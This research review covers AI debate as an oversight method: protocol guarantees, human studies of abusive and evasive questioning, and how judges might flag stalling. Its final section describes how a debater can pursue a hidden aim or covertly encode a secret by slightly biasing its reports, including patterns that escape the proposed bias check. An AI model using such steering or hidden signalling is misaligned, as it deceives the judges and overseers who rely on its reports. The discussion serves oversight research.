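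For other arguments, Bob finds the odds by solving an optimisation problem. He gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is the argument's sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. He then draws a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he hits one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, and the sum is about 3.9.

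Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is one in 64. At that rate, he has a 99% chance of catching the false claim at least once in 293 debates. With 99 subclaims per round, checking everything would mean checking 970,299 claims.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins all 293 debates, so Bob's repeated challenges only require more computation from her. Bob makes the challenges in separate debates, where they provide a larger sample, and she has no reputation to lose by answering them. They would be sealioning if he made them repeatedly in a single debate before an impatient judge.

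Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better with the same arguments if it can only ask humans questions and receive answers. A protocol that could look inside human judgement might do better, but they think looking inside is implausible because it would be like reading the code a person runs on. Alice still has to find an argument that isn't too sensitive, so their protocol doesn't solve the problem with long chains of reasoning.

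### A person questioning one model

Some protocols have no second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs in which a single AI system convinces a verifier. Li and colleagues explain that these proofs work if the result would still hold if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, also has a single model, but a person does the checking and may make mistakes. In each of a limited number of rounds, the person can ask for clarification or make a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails. Clarifying answers use up a round but don't count as evidence, so a model can't get a claim accepted by explaining it well.

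The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by

1 − c(1 − q),

where q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the model says. Suppose δ is 5%, so the target is 20. If each check would catch a false claim half the time and the person performs 90% of checks correctly, each pass divides the evidence by 0.55, and six passes are enough.

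Every check can reject a true claim by mistake. Even if the model always answers adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of surviving six checks. Persistent questioning therefore increases the risk of rejecting a true claim, even when the questioner means well.

Some checks are also too weak to be worth repeating. In one example, a model says that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements at random, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap. If only one of 100 requirements fails, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. With the same 90% reliability, the organiser would need 332 successful checks to accept the schedule, while checking the entire list three times would take only 300.

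The model's answers influence which follow-up questions the organiser asks, so a dishonest model could steer the organiser towards the parts of the schedule that are in order. To guard against this, the organiser chooses before each round, with a fixed probability, whether to make a random check or ask a follow-up. The calculation gives no credit for follow-ups, so it stays valid however the model steers them. If the organiser makes a random check half the time in the earlier example, they need twelve passes instead of six, but they can use the other rounds to pursue whatever looks suspicious.

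### What the guarantees assume

All these protocols need an argument made of separate steps, and most need an agreed rule for combining them. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on how the subclaims decide the main claim, for example by majority. In the debate about fertiliser, the debaters might agree about every figure in the field trial and still dispute whether one farm's results apply elsewhere. No rule for combining subclaims could settle this, because the dispute is about which rule to use. The meaning of a step can also be unclear in ordinary language, and a debater can change it after a challenge unless the opponent can question an earlier copy of that debater.

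The debate protocols also treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. Sampling more people reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. A dishonest debater could steer the debate towards a question that people usually get wrong and win under the rules. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list this as an open problem. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which they admit may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

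The guarantees cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can pursue a hidden aim by adjusting its stated probabilities within the tolerance.

A proof that a good strategy exists doesn't mean training will find it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested debates in ordinary language on 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof problems. Instead of training a model, the group sampled many answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected those a weaker judge favoured. On the programming problems, this selection made the answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain, although the theory relies on a critic that responds as well as it can.

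The critics could not reason privately, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge no longer trusted them. The doubly-efficient protocol would avoid this penalty, because an examiner can consider and discard any number of suspicions before making its one challenge.

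## How well people and models recognise abusive questions

No published experiment seems to have tested the judges of an AI debate against a debater who abuses questions. The closest evidence comes from studies of burden shifting in short dialogues and of manipulative styles in AI debates. Researchers have also tested how well people and language models label questions and answers one at a time.

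### Do people object to burden shifting?

Pragma-dialectics requires people to defend a claim when someone asks them to. In *The Opening Stage*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009) tested whether ordinary people agree. They wrote short dialogues and asked people how reasonable the last remark was. In one, A calls B's friend sneaky, B asks why, and A tells B to explain why the friend isn't sneaky.

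In the first experiment, 39 students rated 48 dialogues set at home, in politics or in science. Twelve ended in burden shifting, twelve in a personal attack and twelve in a tu quoque, which dismisses criticism because the critic does the same thing. The other twelve were sound. Later experiments looked at speakers who evaded the burden of proof without passing it to the other side.

| What the speaker does when asked for reasons | Example | People | Average rating | Sound dialogues |
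|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the burden of proof | "Explain to me why he isn't then" | 39 | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Calls the claim self-evident | "That speaks for itself" | 32 | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Gives a personal guarantee | "I promise you the economy will pick up" | 154 | 3.29 | 5.18 |
| Asks for trust | "Just trust me" | 154 | 2.77 | 5.14 |

Higher ratings mean that people found a move more reasonable. People clearly disapproved of all four moves, and burden shifting got similarly low ratings when it appeared again in the experiment with 154 people.

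Ignoring a question is also rude, so the students might have objected to the speaker's manners. To check this, van Eemeren and colleagues asked some of them to explain their ratings. For burden shifting, about three-quarters identified what was wrong with the argument, and only one comment hinted at rudeness. Many also stated the rule, in words such as "Whoever alleges, has to prove." But barely a third could state it when the speaker called the claim self-evident, and nobody could when the speaker gave a guarantee or asked for trust. Most could still say what was wrong in those cases. They seem to think of the rule mainly when someone says "You prove it", and a debater trained to win would probably be less blunt.

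The setting also affected the ratings. The students found a tu quoque fairly reasonable in discussions at home (4.17) and in politics (4.33), but not in science (2.83). Judges might therefore be stricter if the instructions describe an AI debate as a scientific discussion.

We can learn little about persistent questioning from these experiments, because the person at fault is always the one who made the claim, and the doubter asks for reasons only once. Van Eemeren and colleagues describe two cases in which a speaker no longer has to answer. In one, the speaker has already defended the claim against the same opponent and nothing has changed. In the other, the challenger refuses to commit to anything or to follow the rules. Bob could be at fault in either case, but a dialogue of three remarks is too short to show it. We don't know whether people would excuse Alice for refusing to answer again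 or think she was dodging the question.

The task was also easier than judging a debate, because people knew which remark to assess and didn't have to decide who was right. A debate judge has to find the abusive remark in a longer transcript, and might disapprove of it without changing the verdict.

### Verdicts in manipulated debates

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues measured verdicts. Language models wrote 68 debates about four stories. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, two for each side in each of the four styles. Each side presented favourable facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. The format had no stage for questions, and the seven fallacies in the "fallacy" style did not include burden shifting or loaded questions.

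Human judges shifted overall by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Ordinary attempts at manipulation might have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way.

The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for needless length, and none was statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that any style is harmless, because the study planned for only 80 judges per style, 40 for each manipulated side. If a style really moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards whoever used it, support for a given side would differ by 17.2 points between the two groups of 40. A simple comparison would detect that difference only about a third of the time.

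After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising a manipulation may protect a judge from it, or judges who had just rejected one side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Among judges who explained their verdicts, 77% of those who mentioned physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of the rest. This comparison can't establish that focusing on evidence improves accuracy. If it does, a debater could help the judge by asking questions such as "Which line stops the program?" or hinder the judge by asking about something irrelevant.

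### Polite questions and insincere ones

A sea lion is polite, and people tend to like politeness. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people replies to online posts about personal conflicts. Each reply told the poster, who had asked for advice, that they were in the wrong. Participants also saw rewritten versions that kept this conclusion but acknowledged the poster's point of view more. They rated the rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and the rewrites of AI replies 0.13 points higher. A judge might similarly favour a courteous questioner, although giving advice is quite different from debating.

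Politeness can also cause errors in automated labels. Chen, Leitch and colleagues (2026), in *In Bad Faith*, sorted 397 replies to posts by news organisations and US government agencies into good and bad faith. Two people agreed on 87.7% of the replies (Cohen's kappa 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). ChatGPT agreed with the final human labels on 89% (kappa 0.75). ChatGPT's figures aren't directly comparable with those for the two people, because a third person had settled the disagreements in the final labels.

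ChatGPT's instructions listed personal attacks, changes of subject and sarcasm as signs of bad faith. The signs of good faith included a respectful tone, constructive inquiry and encouraging further interaction, all of which Malki's sea lion shows. The model also received only one post and one reply at a time, so it couldn't detect whether the person had asked the same question before.

The question-and-answer website Quora released a set of questions to train programs to detect insincere ones. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) considered including this task in *SuperGLUE*, a collection of language tests. They defined an insincere question as one meant to make a statement rather than get helpful answers. The early language model BERT scored 67.2 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Briefly trained online workers scored 66.7, and the researchers left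 the task out because the model had done better than people.

The workers' instructions listed three main signs of an insincere question: an exaggerated or rhetorical tone, insults or prejudice, and false or absurd assumptions. One example is a question about why Hispanics move abroad if they are so proud of their countries. Bob's question "Are we sure the data weren't altered?" shows none of these signs, although he may well be using it to make a statement. His question "What do you mean by 'divides'?" also shows none of them, even the third time he asks it.

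Loaded questions are easier to recognise from their wording. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) describes templates for good-faith and bad-faith questions about conspiracy theories. A good-faith question asks what evidence supporters of a theory usually cite. A bad-faith one asks how much longer "they" can keep the conspiracy secret, which assumes the conspiracy exists. A model could learn to spot this assumption without seeing the rest of the conversation.

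### Grading critical questions

A critical question tests a possible weakness in an argument, such as whether a quoted expert is biased. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected nearly 5,000 of them about 220 passages from debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each one of three labels:

- Useful: the answer could challenge an argument in the passage (61% of questions).
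- Unhelpful: the question is valid but unlikely to challenge an argument (23%).
- Invalid: the question can't challenge an argument, for example because it is off topic or could apply to any text (16%).

These labels match the difference between fair and abusive questioning more closely than tone labels do. In the instructions for AI graders, one reason to call a question unhelpful is that the text already answers it.

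The labels can also separate two clarifying questions with similar wording. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, give the example of a speaker who says capitalism in the developed world was not producing "sufficient surpluses". Asking how to define and measure sufficient surpluses is useful because the argument depends on that phrase, but asking how the speaker defines "the developed world" is unhelpful.

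People find these distinctions difficult. Two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.54, even after three rounds of improving the guidelines. Models did much worse when Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked them to label questions. Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor two smaller models agreed with people at a kappa above 0.1. Examples, simpler labels and extra training barely helped. Claude did better at deciding whether a new question asked for the same information as one people had already labelled, with a kappa of 0.57.

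Calvo Figueras and colleagues organised a contest in which 13 teams built systems to write three critical questions about each passage. The best system wrote useful questions 67.6% of the time. Several teams also trained or prompted models to pick out the useful questions, and found that these models labelled most questions useful. A debate judge with this bias would let many stalling questions pass.

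The winning team told its selecting model to favour questions that appeared more than once among the candidates, since repetition might indicate relevance. This reasoning makes sense when separate attempts produce the same question, but not when one debater keeps repeating it. Another team had two models debate whether a question was useful while a third decided. This worked less well than asking a single model, because the debaters lost track of their positions and tried to assess all ten candidate questions at once.

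The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be much better at this. But *ArgBench* (2026), which tested five families of models on 46 tasks, found that they were still weak at assessing the quality of arguments, the hardest of the five skills it covered.

### Detecting evasive answers

A judge can't tell whether a repeated question is abusive without knowing whether the opponent has answered it. A 2026 contest tested how well programs recognise evasive answers. Its data, as *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes, consisted of 3,756 pairs of questions and answers from White House interviews. Programs had to decide whether each answer was a clear reply, a clear non-reply or ambivalent, and which of nine labels described it best. Human annotators agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.64 for clarity and 0.48 for the nine labels. (This was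 Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people.)

*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 80 for clarity and 59 for the nine labels, using several language models together. The second score might have been higher if the team had had time to develop a method for that task, but the scoring was lenient, since a label counted as correct if it matched any annotator's. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the entry that came eighth of 40 on clarity. Its main difficulty was telling ambivalent answers from clear replies, a distinction human annotators often disagreed about too.

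These results suggest that a model could help a judge notice when Bob has dodged a question and Alice is right to ask again. But the labels can't identify stalling. As *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains, a reply that asks for clarification counts as a clear non-reply. The honest debater who asked what "between 5 and 10" meant would get the same label as the dishonest one who pretended not to understand "density". Only 3% of the answers had this label, so programs also had few examples to learn from.

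### Abuse that lies in a sequence

When both sides had to presume that the fertiliser data were genuine, Bob could fairly ask once whether anyone had altered them, but not again after ignoring Alice's request for his reasons. He used the same words both times, so a labeller that sees only the question has to label both instances the same way and will get one wrong, however capable it is.

Adding the previous speech would be enough here, but not always. If Alice answers a question in round one and discusses something else in round two, the judge has to look back to round one when Bob repeats it in round three. Bob may also have reworded it by then. A judge with the whole transcript has to decide three things:

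1. Is Bob asking for the same information as before?
2. Has Alice answered him?
3. Has he given a new reason for asking?

Even if a model gets each of these right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only 73% of the time.

*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) gives an AI judge instructions that could help with the second decision. The judge reads one AI agent's criticism of a scientific hypothesis and another agent's reply. It splits the criticism into separate demands and decides whether the reply answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped each one. The instructions tell it to ignore which side is right. A weak judge in an AI debate could do the same without knowing the correct answer.

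*Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) tries to predict from early exchanges whether an online conversation will turn hostile, and mentions repeated direct questioning as a warning sign in one example. But an honest debater may also ask direct questions repeatedly, and a bad-faith questioner may stay polite throughout.

In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), the model QwQ-32B assessed 100 ten-round conversations in which an AI tutor used Socratic questioning to teach people about fallacies. It checked each whole conversation for several possible faults and matched human labels at least 80% of the time for each fault. This shows that a model can assess a long series of questions, but the figure may overstate how well it detects faults. If a fault appears in only 20 of the 100 conversations, a model that never reports it will also be right 80%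 of the time.

### An experiment that would test this directly

Researchers could start with debates whose correct answer they know, such as disputes about whether a program works. The debaters could follow instructions like those that Carro and colleagues gave theirs, which told them to win and never to concede their side. The researchers would then write several versions of each debate, keeping the lengths equal:

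| Version | What the questioner does after the opponent's first speech |
|---|---|
| No question | Makes a relevant statement |
| Fair repetition | Repeats a question that the opponent has dodged |
| Abusive repetition | Repeats the same question after the opponent has answered it |
| Stalling | Asks for the meaning of a word that the opponent has defined |
| Insinuation | Repeatedly asks whether the evidence is genuine, without giving grounds |

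The questioner would be the honest debater in half of the debates and the dishonest one in the other half. The two repetition versions matter most because they use the same question and differ only in the opponent's earlier answer. Judges who object equally to both are reacting to the repetition itself.

Each person would read one debate and choose a winner before hearing anything about unfair questions. They would then mark any questions they considered unfair. A second group would judge the same questions without the transcripts. If the first group were no better at identifying abuse, its members would probably be going by the wording alone. The researchers could also run the test with AI judges of different abilities.

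Each debate in which the opponent answers the repeated question should also have a version in which she ignores it. Comparing the two would show whether judges penalise her more for wasting words or for appearing evasive.

The experiment would need more judges per style than Liu and colleagues had. It would need about 265 judges for each abusive tactic to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift, assuming each judges one debate and verdicts are close to evenly split. The researchers should also swap the speaking order within each case. Liu and colleagues kept it fixed for each of the four stories, so it is unclear whether the side that spoke first did better because of its position or because it had the more plausible suspect. The researchers should not select debates for their effect on AI judges, because the aim is to learn how much abusive questioning usually matters.

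Edited transcripts can't show whether debaters would learn to abuse questions on their own. In a second experiment, researchers could train debaters only to win and count how often each kind of question appeared as training went on. If abusive questions became more common, the researchers could remove them from some transcripts and check whether the verdicts changed.

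## False charges of bad faith and abuse that breaks no rule

Under a rule against abusive questions, an honest debater can be punished for persisting with good reason, and a dishonest one can escape punishment by never breaking the rule.

Suppose Alice again asks Bob to quote the command in line 3 that stops the program, when line 3 only prints a warning. He gives his evasive reply about good programmers. When she repeats the question, he says, "That's sealioning," and still doesn't quote the command. His accusation is two words long, but to rebut it, Alice has to quote her question and his reply and explain why the reply wasn't an answer, which might take 60 words. If she ignores the accusation, the judge may believe it.

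### What an accuser has to prove

When Olga accused Peter of a fallacy, she had to justify the charge. Krabbe explains that this kind of criticism is more serious than others because it means the other side should never have made the argument and must withdraw it, whereas a counterargument treats the argument as legitimate but not good enough. Bob likewise has to show that Alice's question was out of order, for instance by pointing to where he answered it. He can't, so a judge who enforced this burden would dismiss the charge.

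But the debaters have stopped discussing the program. In *Metadialogues* (2002), Krabbe calls this kind of dialogue about a dialogue a metadialogue, and one metadialogue can lead to another. When Olga accuses Peter of using "sports" in two senses, he could reply that she has named the wrong fallacy because any ambiguity is in his grammar, not in the word. They would then be arguing about her accusation, two levels above their original discussion of the weather.

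Something similar happened at a 2002 meeting of the International Whaling Commission. Iceland wanted to return as a full member but had reservations about the ban on whaling. The delegates argued about whether to admit Iceland instead of discussing whaling. When the chairman refused to hold a vote, they shouted about whether Japan's representative could speak.

Krabbe proposes rules to discourage needless charges without banning justified ones:

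- A party may challenge only the other's latest move, and has to argue that it was not permissible. Both sides must accept whatever rules they had already agreed on.
- If the challenge succeeds, the other party withdraws the move, may make a different one, and pays the costs of the metadialogue.
- If it fails, the move stands. The challenger pays the costs and must return to the original discussion.
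- The same rules apply to challenges at higher levels.

Under these rules, Bob loses and has to respond to Alice's question. Krabbe doesn't specify the penalty, but in AI debate the judge could take the 60 words Alice spent on her defence out of Bob's allowance and add them to hers.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser objected that such penalties have no basis in theory. Innocenti (2020), in *Halting retreats to metadialogues*, replies that people already impose them on each other. Her example is a 2014 post by the writer Brenda Wambui about men who interrupt discussions of sexism to say "not all men". Wambui demands that they stop, and anyone who carries on risks resentment. She risks resentment too if her demand is unfair, which gives readers some reason to think she means it. Innocenti concedes that the original discussion stalls even when the interrupter loses. The same is true of AI debate,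 where the judge can't recover the attention that went to the charge even after giving Alice back her words.

A debater who is about to lose a metadialogue can also start another one. Krabbe's only advice to someone with such an opponent is to abandon the dialogue, which Alice can't do. He mentions a final level at which nobody may challenge anything, and thinks this might work for machines, though for humans it "has a ring of dogmatism". A debate protocol could easily include such a level by allowing one charge, one reply and a ruling that nobody can appeal, but a weak judge's wrong rulings would then stand.

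Mackenzie's formal games avoid the metadialogue. If a player makes an illegal move, the opponent has to object and the move disappears, with no debate about whether it was illegal. This works for violations a computer can recognise, such as repeating a challenge word for word, but Bob's charge depends on whether his remark about good programmers was an answer.

### Definitions that are too strict or too loose

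Some philosophers think we should give up fallacy charges entirely. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, argue that every definition of a fallacy faces a dilemma, which they call the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition picks out clearly bad arguments, but hardly anyone makes them. A looser one covers arguments people do make, but many of those are reasonable.

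For example, textbooks warn against concluding that one event caused another merely because it came first, but few people reason so crudely. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating wild mushrooms may well blame the mushrooms, which is a sensible guess because some mushrooms are poisonous and cause nausea. How good the guess is depends on facts that the textbook definition leaves out, such as how often the person feels sick anyway.

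Sealioning seems to face the same dilemma. If we define it as repeating a question word for word after the opponent has fully answered it, a debater can avoid the charge by changing a few words. A broader definition, such as persistent polite questioning, would cover Socrates, and Alice when she asks Bob for the command a second time.

Boudry and colleagues also point out that a list of fallacies is useful to people with bad arguments. The astronomer Carl Sagan published a "baloney detection kit" to help readers recognise nonsense, and Phillip Johnson, an opponent of evolutionary theory, used it to accuse biologists of appealing to authority and attacking straw men. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Boudry recalls asking his students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. The students began to see fallacies everywhere, but most of their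 charges failed on closer inspection. Boudry had trouble finding clear examples himself, and dropped the exercise. This is one teacher's recollection, but it suggests that an AI judge told to look for sealioning may find it even where there is none.

One reader of the essay replied that people do treat a correlation as stronger evidence than it is, and that a familiar warning helps them notice the mistake. Boudry and colleagues could accept this, since they object to the label rather than the criticism.

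A better reply for our purposes is that their main examples are errors of reasoning, which a person can make alone. We need to know about mushrooms to judge the mushroom argument, but we can judge Alice's repeated question mainly by what Bob said in reply, which the transcript records. The looser definition is therefore less of a problem here, although a weak judge may misread the transcript.

Boudry and colleagues also object to pragma-dialectics, which defines fallacies as violations of the rules for resolving a disagreement. Candidates in a televised presidential debate are trying to win votes, not resolve their disagreement, so it makes little sense to criticise them for refusing to give ground. AI debaters also try to persuade an audience, but they can be given the rules in advance, whereas nobody has told the candidates that they are in a critical discussion.

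Boudry and colleagues recommend asking for clarification instead of making accusations. If someone mentions that a researcher works for a drug company, we can ask how this is relevant to the research. The speaker may explain the connection, deny having meant anything by it, or reveal that the remark was only an attack. Similarly, Bob could ask Alice, "What is missing from my answer?" She would say, "The command," and the judge would see that she was right to ask again. If she had been stalling, she would have had trouble naming anything. Bob could also use this question to stall, but Alice can answer it in two words, whereas she needed 60 to answer the charge of sealioning.

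### What a flag should do

The judge can also look for abuse without waiting for an accusation. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 debates, the honest side presses its opponent hard in 600, and the dishonest side stalls with questions in another 200. If the judge flags 80% of the stalling and 15% of the honest pressing, it flags 160 dishonest debaters and 90 honest ones, so 36% of its flags are false. The share is this high, even though the judge is more than five times as likely to flag stalling as honest pressing, because honest pressing is three times as common.

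Suppose a side that is flagged automatically loses the debate. The effect of this rule depends on who would have won otherwise. Assume the honest side would have won 80% of the debates in which it pressed hard, and the dishonest side would have won 40% of those in which it stalled. Assume also that a side's chance of being flagged doesn't depend on whether it would have won. The table compares this judge with a more cautious one.

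| | Original judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling flagged | 80% (160 debates) | 50% (100 debates) |
| Honest pressing flagged | 15% (90 debates) | 3% (18 debates) |
| False flags | 36% | 15% |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 64 | 40 |
| Correct verdicts reversed | 72 | 14 |
| Change in correct verdicts | −8 | +26 |

The original judge does slightly more harm than good, while the cautious judge catches less stalling but improves the verdicts. When a flag decides the debate, avoiding false flags is more important than catching every abuse.

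Training would change these numbers. If pressing hard raises an honest debater's chance of winning from 70% to 80%, but 15% of those who press lose automatically, the chance falls to 68%, so the debater would do better not to press. Stalling would also become less common, since four out of five attempts would lose. If it fell from 200 debates to 20 while honest pressing stayed the same, the judge would make 16 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 85% of its flags would be false.

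A flag could instead lower the debater's score in training without changing the verdict. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a flag subtracts 0.1. The average penalty is then 0.015 points for pressing and 0.08 for stalling. Pressing is still worthwhile in the example above, because it adds 0.1 to the expected score. Stalling is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than eight percentage points.

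If the debate is zero-sum, however, Bob gains the 0.1 points that Alice loses, so he has a reason to accuse her. With the original judge, a false charge succeeds 15% of the time and gains him 0.015 points on average. If we follow Krabbe's idea of penalizing the loser and deduct 0.02 points for a failed charge, Bob loses 0.002 points on average by making a false charge, while an honest debater still gains 0.076 by making a justified one.

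The mildest option is for a flag to prompt only a ruling on the question. The judge tells the opponent not to answer unless the questioner gives a new reason for asking. This ends 160 cases of stalling, though those debaters can stall again with another question. Ninety honest debaters lose an answer they should have received, but they keep the rest of the debate and can ask the judge to reconsider by quoting the evasive reply. A mistake is still serious if the question was the only way to expose a false claim. With error rates like the original judge's, a ruling still seems safer than a penalty, because an honest debater has a chance to correct the mistake.

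### Following the rules to a bad conclusion

Even a judge who made no mistakes about abuse could reach the wrong verdict. John Biro and Harvey Siegel have argued since 1992 that people can follow every rule of a critical discussion and still reach an unreasonable conclusion. In their example, two voters agree that the most handsome candidate should win an election. They disagree about who that is, discuss it properly, and settle on candidate C. They have resolved their disagreement, but neither has a good reason to vote for C.

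Pragma-dialecticians judge their rules by whether they help to resolve disagreements and whether the parties accept them. In *Arguing with Arguments*, Siegel (2023) replies that a set of rules can pass both tests without making anyone's conclusion better supported. He holds that an argument is good to the extent that its reasons justify believing the conclusion. The reasons don't have to make the conclusion certain, and a well-supported belief can still be false. He accepts that we can also judge arguments by whether they persuade people or settle disputes, but he thinks support for the conclusion comes first.

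Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, defend the voters' discussion, in which the voters assume that handsomeness indicates political strength. People argue mostly when they lack an agreed way to establish the truth, so somebody would have to decide which starting points count as justified. Garssen and van Laar leave that decision to the relevant experts and the people in the discussion. They say that argumentation theorists shouldn't rule out the voters' assumption in advance, absurd as it is, because it might turn out to be true.

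Garssen and van Laar allow less freedom over methods of reasoning. Both parties must accept a method, and it must also help them criticise each other's claims. For example, someone who argues for an action by citing its good effects invites the other party to ask whether those effects are likely and whether they are really good. Garssen and van Laar judge a method by how much criticism it promotes, not by whether it leads to justified beliefs.

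Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, answer that this in effect concedes their point, because a conclusion can be reasonable by the rules and still be unreasonable to believe. They seem right. Garssen and van Laar's reply explains why a theory of discussion might leave starting points unexamined, but a developer who relies on the verdict needs more than a well-conducted discussion.

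Suppose someone invented the figures in the fertiliser debate, where both sides must presume that the data are genuine. Bob asks relevant questions about rainfall and soil, Alice answers them well, and the judge concludes that the fertiliser works. Nobody has stalled or evaded a question, but the conclusion has no real support. Copies of one AI model may be especially prone to this when they debate each other, because they are likely to share false beliefs and leave them unchallenged.

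Garssen and van Laar's question about who decides is easy to answer in an experiment, because researchers know which side is correct and can choose the rules that lead to the most accurate verdicts. This is close to what Siegel wants. In real use nobody knows which side is correct, and good conduct by both debaters is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### Accurate reports with a hidden aim

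A debater can also mislead a judge, or pass on a message, while the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's task, which is to win, from a hidden aim that it pursues through the way it wins. They model its goal as

task score + λ × success at the hidden aim,

where λ is how much the hidden aim matters to it. In one of their examples, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points towards poor maintenance.

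A debater has this freedom whenever a question has several correct answers. Suppose the task is to find any marked entry in a long list, and both halves contain marked entries. A debater can pick from the first half to signal "no" and from the second half to signal "yes", and its answer is correct either way.

Holland and colleagues work out the limits of this abuse in the doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain judgements. Alice wants to convey a secret yes-or-no fact. At each step she honestly estimates the probability of a "yes", then adds a small amount Δ if the secret is "yes" or subtracts Δ if it is "no". This slightly biases the results drawn from these probabilities toward the secret answer, so the transcript carries information about it.

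They prove that this barely affects her chance of winning against an honest opponent if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d sets the protocol's tolerance. When d is at its minimum of 150, that limit is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points, which is a quarter of the error the judge tolerates. If the plan under debate ends in "yes" two-thirds of the time, Alice wins between 65% and 68% of debates with or without the bias.

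The information she can convey grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the transcript has revealed a substantial part of the secret. (The paper's discussion gives ΔT, but the theorem and its proof give Δ²T.) At Δ = 1/2400, Δ²T reaches 1 after 5.76 million steps, so a debate with a dozen steps would reveal almost nothing in this way. Under a looser protocol in which the judge tolerated errors of 10 percentage points, the same formula would allow a Δ of 2.5 points, and Δ²T would reach 1 after only 1,600 steps.

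The proof assumes that no step is almost certain to come out one way, since Alice can't bias such a step much. It also measures how much the transcript reveals, not whether the judge notices or believes it. Revealing a fact may be harmless, and Holland and colleagues don't analyse a debater who tries to make the judge believe something false, although they suggest a way to measure this.

Questions could also serve a hidden aim, although the paper studies only reports. In the bridge debate, Bob could ask when engineers last inspected the cables, who cancelled the repairs and how much the city saved. The first question clearly bears on safety, and he could defend the others by saying that missed repairs weaken a bridge. Each question could pass a test of whether its answer would help settle the dispute, but together they would leave the judge thinking about negligence.

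To catch a consistent bias, Holland and colleagues let the opponent, Bob, make a second kind of challenge. He may stop the debate on the grounds that Alice's reports over the last W steps lean in one direction, even if no single report is wrong enough to challenge. The judge takes fresh samples of all W steps and compares their average difference from Alice's reports with a limit of 1/(4d√W). Averaging over many steps tends to cancel random errors but not a constant bias. Holland and colleagues prove that Alice still wins at least 60% of debates when she argues for a true claim without bias, but at most one in 150 when her bias is 1/(d√W) or more.

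The check can still miss smaller biases. Catching the 1/2400 bias with d = 150 requires a window of W = 256 steps. The judge would then need about 44 million samples for each step, or 11 billion in all, compared with 19.9 million to settle an ordinary challenge. Making the window four times as long only halves the smallest bias the check is sure to catch.

The check also detects only a bias in one direction. Alice could add Δ on odd-numbered steps and subtract it on even-numbered ones to mean "yes", and do the reverse to mean "no". Her average error would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could look for the secret in the transcript. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript confidential. A debater that chooses which true facts to mention about a bridge would be even harder to check, because there are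 no agreed correct probabilities to compare its choices with.
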